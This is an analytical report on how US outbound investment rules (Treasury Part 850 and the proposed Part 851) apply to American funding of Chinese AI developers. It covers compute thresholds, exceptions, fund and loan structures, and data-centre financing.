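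The count works the same way for a company that adapts another firm's base model, if it "develops" the result. Part 850 defines "develop" as any stage before serial production, including "substantive modification" of another firm's product. The Treasury's examples of such modification are advancing or repurposing a model's performance, function or capability, and removing its safeguards. Routine maintenance doesn't qualify, and neither does building an application that uses a third-party model, if the company doesn't design or substantively modify the model. This helps explain why Benchmark reportedly relied on the argument that Manus didn't develop its own models.

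Part 850 also has an exception for companies that customise or fine-tune a third-party model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. A Shanghai bank that adapts a model to help its staff search old files doesn't become a covered foreign person by doing so. The exception doesn't apply if the bank uses the model for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes, or for digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots.

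Adding up the compute makes sense for controlling capability, because otherwise a developer could combine several smaller models, or copy much of a large one, and stay below every threshold. But the start-up in the distillation example exceeds 10²⁵ operations after spending $25,000, because another company paid for nearly all the compute in its total. An investor may not be able to calculate the total, since some developers publish nothing about their training compute.

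### Planned runs and uncounted compute

Companies usually raise money before they train, but the test in Part 850 is whether a company "engages in" covered work at the time of the deal. A company can't avoid the rules by stopping the work during a funding round and resuming it afterwards. The Treasury also says the present tense doesn't exempt a company that raises American money for the specific purpose of doing covered work. If the Hangzhou developer had only a design for its model and told investors that the round would pay for training it, the deal would probably be covered.

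A funding round for "research and general corporate purposes" is harder to classify. The developer may want to train a large model but not have decided its size or promised to spend this money on it. If the developer has no other covered work, an American investor might reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report, even though the money could still pay for the training run. The rules are stricter for joint ventures and new operations in China, where the investor's plans for covered work can be enough to bring the deal under the rules.

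The thresholds cover training compute but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each one, so two systems with the same training compute may differ considerably in ability. The thresholds also apply to each system separately, so abandoned models and separate experiments probably don't count, even though final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

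### The proposed ban on investing in any AI developer

Part 851 would make these calculations unnecessary, because its ban would apply regardless of an AI system's purpose or training compute. According to Holland & Knight, the Treasury's reasons are that no single benchmark or threshold can now reliably distinguish advanced models from others, and that end uses have become harder to isolate. Developers now improve models in other ways, such as synthetic data and new post-training techniques, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*.

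The ban would extend beyond companies that train models to those that make AI-enabled robots, autonomous vehicles, or applications and tools that run on a generative model. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of a third-party model would count as a developer. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) gives the example of an agentic harness, software that lets a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Under Part 850, a company that sells a harness for someone else's unmodified model may well be outside the programme.

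The meaning of "develop" would also expand to include work done through affiliates, turning another party's designs into a finished product, and high-level oversight. The National Law Review concludes that contract manufacturers and holding companies could be developers even when others do the technical work. The Cayman parent in the earlier ownership example could therefore count not only through the test of its finances but also as a developer itself, if it directed the Beijing company's AI work.

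Holland & Knight identifies only one express exception, for using an off-the-shelf third-party system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes. It covers fine-tuning the system, as long as the result is not for sale or licensing. The Shanghai bank could keep using its adapted tool to search its own files, but if it sold the tool to other banks, covered American investment in the bank would be prohibited. The proposal's new exception for deals of up to $50,000 applies only to notifiable transactions, so it wouldn't allow that investment. Holland & Knight expects the prohibition to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product.

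The difficulties of counting compute support the Treasury's reasoning. The Hangzhou developer's status depended on whether the count included generated answers, and the distilled model passed the threshold because of compute someone else had used. A ban on investment in all AI developers would spare investors these estimates, and companies would gain nothing by staying just below a threshold. A model sold for civilian use may also be useful to an army, so a developer's stated intentions provide limited reassurance.

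But the lack of a reliable measure doesn't by itself justify a ban, because the Treasury could also avoid measuring compute by making every covered investment in an AI developer notifiable. To justify prohibiting them all, it would also have to judge that American money and help are too risky even for developers of ordinary commercial products. In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector and rejected the idea, because it expected a significantly greater economic impact and wanted to leave out commercial systems with no potential national security consequences. It also acknowledged that investors from other countries, including some that are not US allies, might replace Americans in prohibited deals. The company would then still get its money, but from investors with no duty to report to the United States.

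Critics may also have an argument based on the statute. According to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026), the COINS Act requires the Treasury to identify prohibited and notifiable technologies within a list of sectors that includes AI systems. A strict reading could require both prohibited and notifiable technologies in each sector. The requirement could also let the Treasury divide the sectors as it sees fit, which the proposal seems to assume.

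The Treasury has invited suggestions for other approaches to the same goal. It already received one in 2024, during the earlier rulemaking, when a commenter recommended prohibiting investment connected with the large computing clusters needed to train frontier models. The commenter proposed identifying these clusters by network speed and theoretical maximum capacity, and the Treasury said it intended to consider something similar in future updates. A cluster test would miss distilled models, and it would need a rule for developers that rent clusters. But it has a clear advantage over counting training operations when tracing investment, because whoever builds a cluster has to raise the money for the chips before any training starts.

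### The effect on tracing

Under Part 850, the fund in the Hangzhou example notifies the Treasury if the count stays below 10²⁵. The Treasury then learns that an American fund owns $20 million of shares in a company about two years behind the frontier. If the developer trains a much larger model in 2027, the government already has a record of one American shareholder. Under Part 851, the fund could not buy the shares, and the developer might raise the same $20 million in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen without any report to the Treasury.

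The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, including some for semiconductor deals, so a defender of the ban could argue that the record was never worth much. It is also reasonable to prefer stopping an investment to recording it. But in 2024 the Treasury said it expected notifications to do more than record single deals, by helping to show sector trends and related capital flows and informing later policy. For AI, those notifications would end with the first deals under Part 851.

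The Treasury proposes to offer non-binding feedback on prospective deals. Anyone with a direct financial interest in a deal could request it once a binding document sets out the main terms. These requests might be a new source of information for the Treasury about some AI deals where it is unclear whether the rules apply. But they would be voluntary, and an investor whose target plainly develops AI would have no reason to make one.

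Investors' own files would probably also contain less information. Part 850 gives an investor a reason to ask a company about parameters, tokens, chips and base models, and the Treasury can demand information from investors later. Under Part 851, the investor would only need to establish whether the company develops an AI system. A company that spent $700 million training a frontier model and one that sells a homework app built on somebody else's model would both be developers, and the investor's legal duties would give it no reason to distinguish between them.

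## Equity, minority stakes and investment funds

The simplest way for an American to invest in a Chinese AI developer is to buy shares in it. Part 850 covers the purchase if the buyer knows, or has reason to know, that the developer is a covered foreign person. The definition of a covered transaction sets no minimum percentage or dollar amount (U.S. Treasury, 2024), so an American buying 0.01% of a private developer for $40,000 may have to report the purchase or forgo it. The rules except publicly traded securities, so buying 4% of a listed developer for $400 million usually creates no such duty.

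This follows from the Treasury's concern with the non-financial help investors bring. An early investor in a private start-up is more likely to provide it than someone with a few per cent of a listed company. If the aim were to trace money, the opposite arrangement would be more useful, because the larger payment could rent 10,000 times as much computing.

The definition also counts purchases of both new and existing shares as acquisitions of an equity interest. Money paid for new shares goes to the developer, but money paid for a founder's existing shares goes to the founder and leaves the developer's budget unchanged. The total value of covered deals would therefore overstate the American money that developers received.

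### Convertible instruments, joint ventures and new operations

Young companies often raise money through instruments that are not yet shares. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, and a warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. Part 850 treats both as contingent equity interests. Acquiring one is a covered transaction on the same terms as buying shares, and later converting it into shares can be a second covered transaction if the investor acquired the note or warrant on or after 2 January 2025.

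In an example from the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), an American who acquires convertible debt in a company doing notifiable work reports the acquisition to the Treasury. The American has to report again when the debt converts because the company is still doing the same work, even though it receives no new money.

The tier can change between purchase and conversion. Suppose an American fund bought a $5 million convertible note from the Hangzhou developer when the developer's largest model had taken 9.6×10²⁴ operations to train. The developer has since trained one with 2×10²⁵. Buying the note was notifiable, but converting it would be prohibited. The fund would have to sell the note or wait for repayment, and the developer would have the use of the money in the meantime.

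Part 851 would exempt instruments acquired before its effective date from its new rule on conversions, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). An American could apparently buy a convertible note from a Chinese AI developer while such deals are still notifiable, then convert it into shares after new purchases have become illegal.

Part 850 also sets no minimum stake or size for joint ventures. It covers an American's entry into a joint venture anywhere in the world with a person of a country of concern if the American knows that the venture will do covered work or plans to. A laboratory in Singapore could therefore be covered even if an American company owns 90% of it and a Chinese partner owns 10%.

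The rules on new operations cover an American who acquires, leases or develops land, property or other assets in China, if the American knows or plans that this will lead to covered work there. In one of the Treasury's examples, an American buys a factory after studying how to refit it for such work. In another, an American buys land for an unrelated Chinese chipmaker to use so that it can make more chips at lower cost, though the American may not give the chipmaker any money. To judge what an investor planned, the Treasury looks at evidence such as business plans, board presentations and correspondence with the company.

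### The exceptions

An investor whose deal qualifies for an exception may go ahead without notifying the Treasury, even if the developer's models took far more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

*Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (Wolber and Bhavsar, 2026), a guide for the fund managers' association AIMA, explains that the exception for publicly traded securities covers those traded on an exchange or over the counter. Most trading in listed shares only moves money between investors, so exempting it makes funding only slightly harder to trace. But listed companies also sell new shares, and the Treasury confirmed in FAQs published on 23 December 2025 that the exception covers these follow-on offerings if the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading and carry the same material rights. It also covers instruments that convert only into listed shares, or into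 listed shares and cash. A listed developer can therefore raise new American money for a training run without any report to the Treasury.

This exception does not override other restrictions. According to Skadden, the COINS Act requires Americans to sell their interests in companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, some of which may be publicly traded.

Americans may also buy shares in investment companies regulated under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which include mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds. This exception covers only the purchase of the fund's shares. An American mutual fund is itself a US person, so it has to apply the rules if it buys shares in a private Chinese developer.

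Part 850 also makes an exception for business development companies, which mostly finance smaller businesses. Part 851 would drop that exception but keep the one for registered funds, according to Dechert. The effect may be small, because shares in a listed business development company could still qualify as publicly traded securities. The Treasury has also asked for comments on whether to except certain investment companies registered abroad.

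A derivative is a contract whose value depends on another asset. The exception in Part 850, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, covers a derivative that gives the investor no right to acquire equity, no rights associated with equity and no claim on the company's assets. A swap that pays an American investor the gains on a developer's shares in cash could qualify. The investor's money goes to the bank on the other side of the contract, but the bank may buy the shares to protect itself against a rise in their price. The swap can then add to demand for the shares even though the investor never owns any.

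Dechert reports that Part 851 would remove the condition that an exempt derivative must not confer a right to acquire equity. Read literally, this change could exempt an option to buy private shares, even though such an option is also a contingent equity interest. The final rule will need to specify which provision applies.

The buyout exception covers an acquisition after which the company is no longer a covered foreign person. It fits a company incorporated outside China whose only tie to China is its shareholders. It would not cover an American's purchase of an entire company incorporated in Beijing that kept training large models, because a company incorporated in China remains a person of a country of concern whoever owns it.

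Finally, Part 850 makes an exception for money that an investor had bindingly committed to a fund or similar vehicle before 2 January 2025 but had not yet paid in. These funds have often not chosen their investments when the investor signs. If an American promised $50 million to a venture fund in 2023, the exception would still apply when the fund called the money in 2026. It does not cover direct share purchases, so the rules could apply to an American who agreed to buy a developer's shares in December 2024 and closed the deal in January 2025. Venture funds commonly call capital over several years, so money promised before the programme began may still be reaching Chinese developers.

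Part 851 would have a similar exception for commitments made before its own effective date, but according to the National Law Review summary, Part 850 may still cover those commitments.

Smaller exceptions include one for shares that employees receive as pay and one for certain dealings between an American parent and its foreign subsidiary.

### New exceptions for underwriters and small deals

A company that sells shares to the public usually hires banks to organise the sale. American banks may already do this work under Part 850 if they don't acquire an interest in the company, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). But an underwriter often promises to buy the shares itself and resell them. The Treasury's 2024 guidance treats that purchase as a covered transaction if the shares are unlisted and the company is a covered foreign person.

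The December 2025 guidance eased this for companies that are already listed. According to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, an underwriter may acquire shares in a follow-on offering if they are interchangeable with those already trading. Covington notes that the COINS Act creates a broader exception for underwriting services, which Part 851 would implement. This matters for tracing because the underwriter's payment goes to the developer, even if the underwriter holds the shares only briefly before selling them to investors who may be of any nationality.

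Part 851's exception for deals of up to $50,000 covers only notifiable deals, so even a $10,000 purchase of shares in a private Chinese AI developer would be illegal. The exception would help investors in areas that stay notifiable, such as ordinary chips and some hypersonic components. Some news reports have wrongly described it as a general exemption for small investments. At $2 per chip-hour, $50,000 would rent enough compute for about 3.6×10²² FLOP, roughly a third of Part 850's lowest compute threshold.

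### Rights that cancel an exception

Four of the exceptions require the investor to stay passive. They do not apply if the investment gives an American any rights over the covered foreign person beyond "standard minority shareholder protections".

| Exception | Lost with extra rights? | Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded securities | Yes | Kept, with no change in substance |
| Registered funds | Yes | Kept, but not for business development companies |
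| Derivatives | Yes | Kept, with fewer conditions |
| Limited partners in foreign funds | Yes | Kept, but other provisions may cover the same investment |
| Full buyouts | No | Kept |
| Earlier binding commitments | No | Kept, with a later cut-off date |

Part 850 gives six examples of standard protections without defining the term. They include the power to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. Wolber and Bhavsar say the Treasury regards such rights as defensive because they protect a minority shareholder from the majority. A right to direct the company's operations is much more likely to disqualify the investment from the exception.

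The Treasury used to say that the right to nominate directors under Chinese company law was not a standard protection, but it changed its position in December 2025 to reflect amendments to that law. An American investor can now have a right to nominate a director, meaning to propose one for election, and keep the exception if similar shareholders have the same right solely because of their shareholding. An investor with a right to appoint a director still loses the exception.

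An American fund that buys 4% of a listed Chinese developer for $400 million is exempt from reporting the deal if it gets the same rights as other 4% shareholders. If a side agreement lets the fund appoint one director, the whole investment loses the exemption and becomes notifiable or prohibited, depending on the developer's work, even though the developer receives the same amount of money.

### The Zhipu and MiniMax listings

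In an initial public offering (IPO), investors agree to buy shares before trading begins and own listed shares soon afterwards. Part 850 does not directly address whether the public-securities exception covers these purchases. In its commentary on the 2024 rule, the Treasury said that buying unlisted equity to facilitate an IPO, for example to resell it, was a covered transaction. It considered such purchases much more likely to bring a company prominence and other intangible benefits.

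Lawyers disagreed about whether ordinary investors buying shares in an IPO could use the exception for publicly traded securities. According to Wolber and Bhavsar, the cautious view was that the exception applied only after the IPO, once shares were trading between investors. Others thought it covered an investor that bought for its own account and had no role in promoting the sale. The December 2025 guidance supports the second view. Shares qualify if they are publicly traded when the American investor acquires them, even if the investor signed the subscription agreement before the listing.

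Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) says the guidance broadens the exception, and Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) says the guidance adopts positions the industry had argued for.

MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) listed in Hong Kong weeks later, each raising more than $500 million. Companies listing in Hong Kong often recruit cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy a fixed amount at the offer price and are named in the prospectus. MiniMax's cornerstone investors included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Neither is a US person, so their purchases were outside the US programme unless a US person directed them.

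An American cornerstone investor would probably have been able to use the exception. Wolber and Bhavsar report a broad and growing consensus that the Treasury would accept this, although its guidance doesn't mention cornerstone investors by name. They warn that investors in some markets may receive their shares slightly before the listing takes effect. The guidance applies only "absent additional facts", and the Treasury has not said which facts would change the answer.

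A mistake would have been more serious with Zhipu than with MiniMax. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, so a covered purchase of its shares is prohibited regardless of how much compute it uses. An American who received Zhipu shares just before they began trading might have broken the prohibition. With MiniMax, the same mistake might have been only a failure to file a report, if its largest model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and no other prohibition applied. Once trading began, the outbound rules let Americans buy ordinary stakes in either company.

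Both companies said that they would spend most of the proceeds on research and development. If each company spent $500 million on research and development compute, and final training runs took the fractions that Denain and Wu estimated, Zhipu would have about $62 million for final runs and MiniMax about $113 million. Those are upper limits, since neither company will spend everything on compute. Still, both amounts exceed $56 million, the top of the range calculated earlier for the cost of 10²⁵ operations at a Chinese developer. Americans could therefore buy listed shares and help pay for a model large enough to make it illegal for them to buy unlisted shares in its developer.

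Stock exchange disclosures provide more information about the buyers than the US programme does. The prospectuses list the cornerstone investors, and Hong Kong law requires shareholders with 5% or more of a listed company to disclose their stakes. But an American fund that bought 3% on the open market might appear in neither.

### American investors in foreign funds

Pension funds, universities and other institutions often let a venture fund choose which start-ups to invest in. They join the fund as limited partners and commit capital, which the manager calls as it finds investments. If the manager is American, the manager or the fund itself has duties under Part 850. A separate rule covers American limited partners in funds organised abroad.

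Under that rule, the American's stake in the fund is a covered transaction only if the American knows, when acquiring it, that the fund is likely to invest in a person of a country of concern in the AI, semiconductor or quantum sector, and the fund then makes a deal that would be covered if an American made it. In one Treasury example, a foreign fund says in its prospectus that it will invest in leading AI companies, including some in a country of concern. It makes such an investment a year after fundraising ends. The American should have expected this from the prospectus, so the stake is notifiable or prohibited depending on what the fund bought.

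One exception to the limited-partner rule covers Americans who commit no more than $2 million, unless the investment also carries extra governance rights. The limit counts commitments to both the fund and its co-investment vehicles, which are side funds that put more money into some of the same companies. An American who commits $2 million to each is therefore over the limit. But the limit applies to each investor separately, so fifty Americans could together commit $100 million to one foreign fund without a report.

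At the $2 price used in the background section, $2 million would rent about 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which is fourteen times Part 850's general notification threshold. Seven investors who each committed that amount, the most the limit allows, could together pay for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, $2 million would rent about 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP. A fund normally divides its capital among several companies, so one investor's whole commitment is unlikely to pay for a single run. Still, the limit is a significant sum for a developer buying compute, even though the Treasury regards it as small for an investor.

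The limit reflects the same concern about intangible benefits. Wolber and Bhavsar explain that the Treasury thinks a small investor in a pooled fund has little incentive or opportunity to provide such benefits.

The other way is to obtain a binding contractual assurance that the fund won't use the American investor's capital for prohibited or notifiable deals. The commitment then has no upper limit. The investor should get the assurance before investing.

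### From a pension fund to a laboratory

Suppose an American pension fund commits $30 million to a Cayman Islands feeder fund, which collects money from several investors and passes it to a larger fund. The larger fund, also in the Cayman Islands, has $300 million in total. A Singapore firm manages both funds, and no American takes part in its decisions. The larger fund makes fifteen investments of $20 million each, including one in new shares of the Hangzhou developer. Ignoring fees, $2 million of the pension fund's money reaches the developer, or about 6.7 cents of each dollar it committed.

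| Step | Who has duties under Part 850 | What they must find out |
|---|---|---|
| The pension fund joins the feeder fund | The pension fund | Whether the larger fund is likely to invest in Chinese AI, chip or quantum companies |
| The feeder fund pays the larger fund | Nobody new | Nothing further |
| The larger fund buys the developer's shares | The pension fund | That the purchase has happened, who owns the developer and what AI work it does |
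| The developer rents chips | Nobody | Nothing |

Investing through the feeder fund doesn't exempt the pension fund from the rules. The Treasury says a US person who uses an intermediary to invest in a fund may be making an indirect covered transaction, and the number of intermediaries generally doesn't matter. The Singapore manager knows the most about the developer but has no duty to the Treasury. If the feeder fund were a Delaware partnership, it would be a US person and would itself have to ask the same questions about the larger fund.

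The pension fund's completion date is the day the larger fund acquires the developer's shares, perhaps two years after the pension fund signed its commitment. The pension fund then has 30 days to notify the Treasury, so it needs the manager to report the purchase quickly and pass on details of the developer's models. If the manager instead chooses a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, that choice could make the pension fund's own investment illegal. Large investors therefore have a strong reason to insist on an assurance.

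If the pension fund has one, the manager leaves it out of the Hangzhou investment and uses $20 million from the other investors. The pension fund still pays in its $30 million, now spread over the other fourteen investments at about $2.14 million each instead of $2 million. The other investors put $2 million more into Hangzhou and $2 million less into the other fourteen combined. The developer still gets $20 million, the pension fund has complied, and the Treasury receives no report.

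The assurance would reduce the developer's funding only if the manager couldn't replace the pension fund's money, for instance because most of the investors were Americans with similar assurances. It does keep the pension fund from profiting directly from the developer, and removes one of the pension fund's reasons to help the developer.

### Funds that already own covered companies

Under Note 1 to the definition of a covered transaction, a limited partner does not indirectly acquire equity when it invests in a fund and the fund "then acquires" a covered stake. This wording refers to later purchases, so an American's investment in a fund that already owns shares in a covered company could be treated differently.

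The Treasury's examples show what it considers an indirect investment. If an American buys shares in a special-purpose vehicle set up to buy into a covered company, the purchase is covered. If an American invests in an operating company that has some covered subsidiaries, the investment usually is not covered unless the company itself meets the financial test for holding companies. The investment is also covered if the company's prospectus says that it is raising money partly to fund those subsidiaries, because the American then knows where the money is going.

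The explanation accompanying Part 851 is stricter on funds. According to Dechert, the Treasury says that investing in a fund with existing covered holdings may be an indirect covered transaction, separately from the limited-partner rule. The $2 million limit and the assurance apply only to the limited-partner rule, so meeting either might not be enough. According to another analysis in the National Law Review (2026), the changes will probably increase the compliance burden on limited partners.

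This would matter most for second-hand fund stakes and continuation vehicles, which are new funds that managers set up to buy companies from their older funds, often so that existing investors can leave. If an American pays $500,000 for somebody else's stake in a fund that already owns shares in the Hangzhou developer, the purchase could be a prohibited transaction under Part 851, even though it is well below $2 million and all the money goes to the seller of the stake. If the developer were listed, the same American could buy $500,000 of new shares in a follow-on offering, and the money would go directly to the developer.

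The stricter rule may still affect developers indirectly. Investors are more willing to fund a private company if they expect to sell their stake later, and excluding American buyers makes that harder. But such a sale only transfers ownership, so a report of one isn't evidence of new money for training.

### The case for leaving out passive money

Supporters of the exceptions argue that a passive investor gives a rival country little it couldn't get elsewhere. Someone who buys listed shares doesn't recruit engineers or advise the company on products. If Americans had to avoid every listed company that does covered work, index funds and ordinary savers would have to investigate businesses they have no influence over. The developer would lose little, because other investors could buy the shares.

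This argument is strongest for existing shares. An American who buys them from a Korean investor gives the developer no cash, so a ban would mainly change who owns the shares. The argument is weaker for IPOs and follow-on offerings, where the developer receives the proceeds. Cornerstone investors are also not entirely passive, since companies publish their names partly to encourage others to buy. That is close to the prominence the Treasury worried about in 2024, but its later guidance depends on whether the shares are listed when they are bought, not on how much the investor's name helped sell them.

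The more basic objection is that a developer can spend a passive investor's money in the same way as any other investor's. The same objection applies to the pension fund example, where separating American capital on paper did not change how much the developer had to spend.

Even if other investors replaced American ones, they might demand a lower share price, so a developer would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. The size of the drop would depend on how much of the demand for shares is American, and because of the exceptions, the Treasury doesn't routinely collect figures on this. If American investors are easy to replace, that is a good reason not to ban these investments, but not a reason to exempt them from reporting.

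A reporting rule designed to trace funding could exempt trades between investors and cover only sales of new shares. It could require American funds and banks to report large purchases in IPOs and follow-on offerings, without prohibiting them. This rule would cover far fewer deals than one for all trading in listed shares, and the reports would at least concern money that went to the developer.

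## Loans, data-centre vehicles and leases

An American who lends a private Chinese AI developer $400 million at a fixed interest rate usually has nothing to report, unlike one who buys even a small number of its shares. The lender doesn't need an exception because Part 850's definition of a covered transaction leaves out ordinary loans.

### The loans that Part 850 covers

Part 850 covers two kinds of loan to a covered foreign person. The first is a convertible loan, which counts as a contingent equity interest. The second gives the lender an interest in the borrower's profits, a right to appoint directors, or comparable rights "characteristic of an equity investment but not typical of a loan". The knowledge test for share purchases applies to both.

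The 2024 proposal would also have covered loans that let the lender make management decisions. Commenters asked whether this included covenants, which are promises borrowers routinely make to lenders, such as not taking on more debt. The U.S. Department of the Treasury replaced the phrase with the present wording and said it did not intend to cover debt without equity-like features. A covenant that stops the Hangzhou developer from selling its chips therefore wouldn't bring a loan into the programme. A clause paying the lender 2% of the developer's profits would bring it in, even if the lender had no say in the business.

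A shareholder has more reason than a lender to provide the intangible benefits that concern the Treasury, because the shareholder gains if the company grows, whereas the lender's interest stays the same.

| What an American does | Part 850 |
|---|---|
| Lends to the developer at a fixed rate | Not covered |
| Lends against the developer's chips | Not covered |
| Lends against shares in the developer | Not covered when the loan is made |
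| Takes possession of those shares after a default | Usually covered |
| Lends in return for interest and a share of profits | Covered |
| Lends with a right to appoint a director | Covered |
| Buys a convertible note | Covered as a contingent equity interest |

Outbound investment screening does not cover a plain loan, whatever the loan's size or the developer's training compute. An American could lend to a company that had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, unless sanctions or other laws forbade it.

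Suppliers can come under the rules by accident. One commenter asked the Treasury to exempt contracts in which companies sell goods on credit and take convertible interests as protection against non-payment, but the final rule contains no such exemption. An American company owed money by a Chinese developer could therefore make a covered transaction if it accepted warrants as security for the unpaid bills, but not if it only waited for payment.

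### Pledged shares and default

Lenders often ask a borrower to pledge shares that they can take if the borrower doesn't repay. Under Part 850, neither making such a loan nor buying it from another lender counts as acquiring equity, but later taking possession of the shares does. The Treasury says the lender then has the opportunity and incentive to help the company as any other shareholder would.

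Foreclosing on shares is not a covered transaction if the borrower pledged them before 2 January 2025, or if the lender didn't know, when it made or bought the loan, that the shares were in a covered foreign person. The Treasury clarified the second exclusion because commenters feared that a borrower might start covered work during the life of a loan and leave the lender unable to collect.

Suppose an American fund lends $50 million against shares in a Beijing software company that does no covered work. A year later the company trains a model with 5×10²⁴ operations, and a year after that it defaults. The fund may take the shares without notifying the Treasury. If the company had already trained the model when it borrowed, the fund would have to report the foreclosure. The Treasury would then learn about the loan only because of the default, two years after the company received the money.

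Another exception covers loans shared by a group of banks, called a syndicate. After a default, a US bank in the syndicate may acquire voting shares if it can't act against the borrower on its own and is not the "syndication agent", according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Excepted transaction*. McGuireWoods' *Outbound Investment Rules and Implications on U.S. Loan Documentation*, a law firm guide, notes that American loan agreements more commonly say "administrative agent". It warns that an agent that seizes collateral for the group could itself make a covered transaction.

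Commenters asked the Treasury to extend this exception to lenders that aren't banks. It refused, reasoning that banks don't usually run companies and would normally sell the shares to recover their money. The distinction matters for AI because investment funds do much of the lending against chips.

The cut-off date can also cause problems for older loans. Mayer Brown (2025) considers credit lines to business development companies particularly exposed. These borrowers hold convertible debt and preferred shares as well as ordinary loans, and they reaffirm their pledge of assets each time a lender extends the credit line. A lender may therefore have difficulty relying on a pledge first made in 2023 and reaffirmed in 2026.

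Banks have responded by sending borrowers questionnaires and adding promises about covered work to loan agreements, according to McGuireWoods. The Loan Syndications and Trading Association, a trade body, published model clauses on the day Part 850 took effect. Some borrowers resist such clauses because they restrict later deals. Lenders' files may therefore contain useful information about a borrower's AI work, but no one has to send that information to the Treasury for a plain loan.

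### The COINS Act and the proposed rule

Summaries of the COINS Act describe its coverage of debt differently. A Military.com article, *COINS Act* (2026), lists "debt arrangements" among the covered transactions without qualification. Covington refers instead to certain types of debt financing, as does Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025).

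The statute supports the law firms' view. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, the act covers a loan if it gives the lender an interest in profits, a right to appoint directors, or comparable rights not typical of a loan. This clause, 50 U.S.C. 4589(4)(A)(ii) in PolicyRisk's numbering, has almost exactly the same wording as Part 850. Another clause covers the conversion of debt into shares, but neither covers a plain loan.

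The act adds an exception for transactions "secondary to a covered national security transaction" and lists bank lending as an example, though Pillsbury omits it from its list of examples. If a bank lends $15 million to an American venture fund, which spends the money on shares in a Chinese developer, the fund's purchase is the covered transaction and the bank's loan is secondary to it.

The exception is harder to apply if the bank lends directly to the developer and takes a share of its profits. That loan is itself the covered transaction, so it isn't obviously secondary. A bank might argue that the act names bank lending without attaching further conditions. The effect of the proposed bank-lending exception will depend on how the final rule resolves this point. An exception limited to banks wouldn't help a private credit fund (an investment fund that makes loans), though the fund wouldn't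 need one for a plain loan.

The U.S. Treasury says Part 851 would incorporate certain definitions and concepts from Part 850 where they are consistent with the act. The two tests for loans already match, so keeping the current test would create no conflict. The consequences for AI would still change, because a loan that gives the lender a share of profits would be prohibited even if the developer's models were small.

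Plain loans could then become more attractive. An American fund that couldn't buy $20 million of shares in the Hangzhou developer could lend it $20 million instead. A young company may struggle to pay interest, so the fund would want collateral, and chips would be better collateral than shares if the fund could not legally take the shares. A ban on buying shares could therefore encourage loans secured by chips, the kind of finance most directly tied to compute.

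The Treasury could respond by extending the rules to plain loans for large training clusters. Arnold & Porter highlights that the act lets it add other kinds of transaction that contribute to a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, after consulting congressional committees and the public. The exception for bank lending could complicate such a rule for banks, but not for bondholders or private credit funds.

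### How a data centre borrows

An AI developer can use a data centre without borrowing the money to build it. The usual arrangement works as follows:

1. Investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that holds only this project's assets and debts, and put in some of the money as equity.
2. The vehicle borrows the rest from banks, funds or bondholders.
3. It buys buildings, chips or both, and usually pledges them to the lenders.
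4. The developer signs a lease and pays rent.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt. Its owners keep what remains.

Suppose a vehicle spends $200 million on 5,000 chips as fast as the H100, along with their servers and networking. Its owners provide $40 million, and lenders provide $160 million at 9% interest over four years. Repaying the debt in equal annual payments takes about $49 million a year. If the developer pays $60 million a year in rent, about $11 million is left each year for other costs and for the owners.

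At the chip speed assumed earlier, this cluster could train a model at Part 850's prohibition threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. The lenders would have paid for four-fifths of the cluster.

If the developer stops paying after two years, the vehicle still owes $87 million. If the chips then sell for $70 million, the lenders lose $17 million and the owners' stake is worthless. Lenders therefore care a great deal about the tenant's credit and how quickly chips lose value.

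Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a much larger example. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of a joint venture, and Meta owns 20%. The venture is developing the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, at a cost of about $27 billion. A Blue Owl vehicle called Beignet Investor raised most of the money by selling bonds privately. The asset manager PIMCO reportedly bought about $18 billion of them.

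Meta will rent the campus under leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. Relying on four years of rent would be a considerable risk for investors in long-dated bonds, so Meta also gave a guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, it must pay compensation up to a cap. Losses beyond the cap would fall first on the venture's owners and then on the bondholders.

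The $27 billion doesn't include the AI chips, so a full list of the Hyperion bond buyers would show who paid for the buildings but not who paid for the processors inside them. Other vehicles buy chips. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan for a $20 billion vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years. The plan included up to $12.5 billion in debt and up to $2 billion in equity from Nvidia.

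CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, borrows against chips more directly. In May 2024 it announced a $7.5 billion debt facility led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. Carlyle, BlackRock and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ also took part. A CoreWeave subsidiary draws the money as it buys equipment, and the lenders have claims on its chips and customer contracts. They would lose money if the debt exceeded the combined total of the customers' payments, the value of the chips and what CoreWeave could pay.

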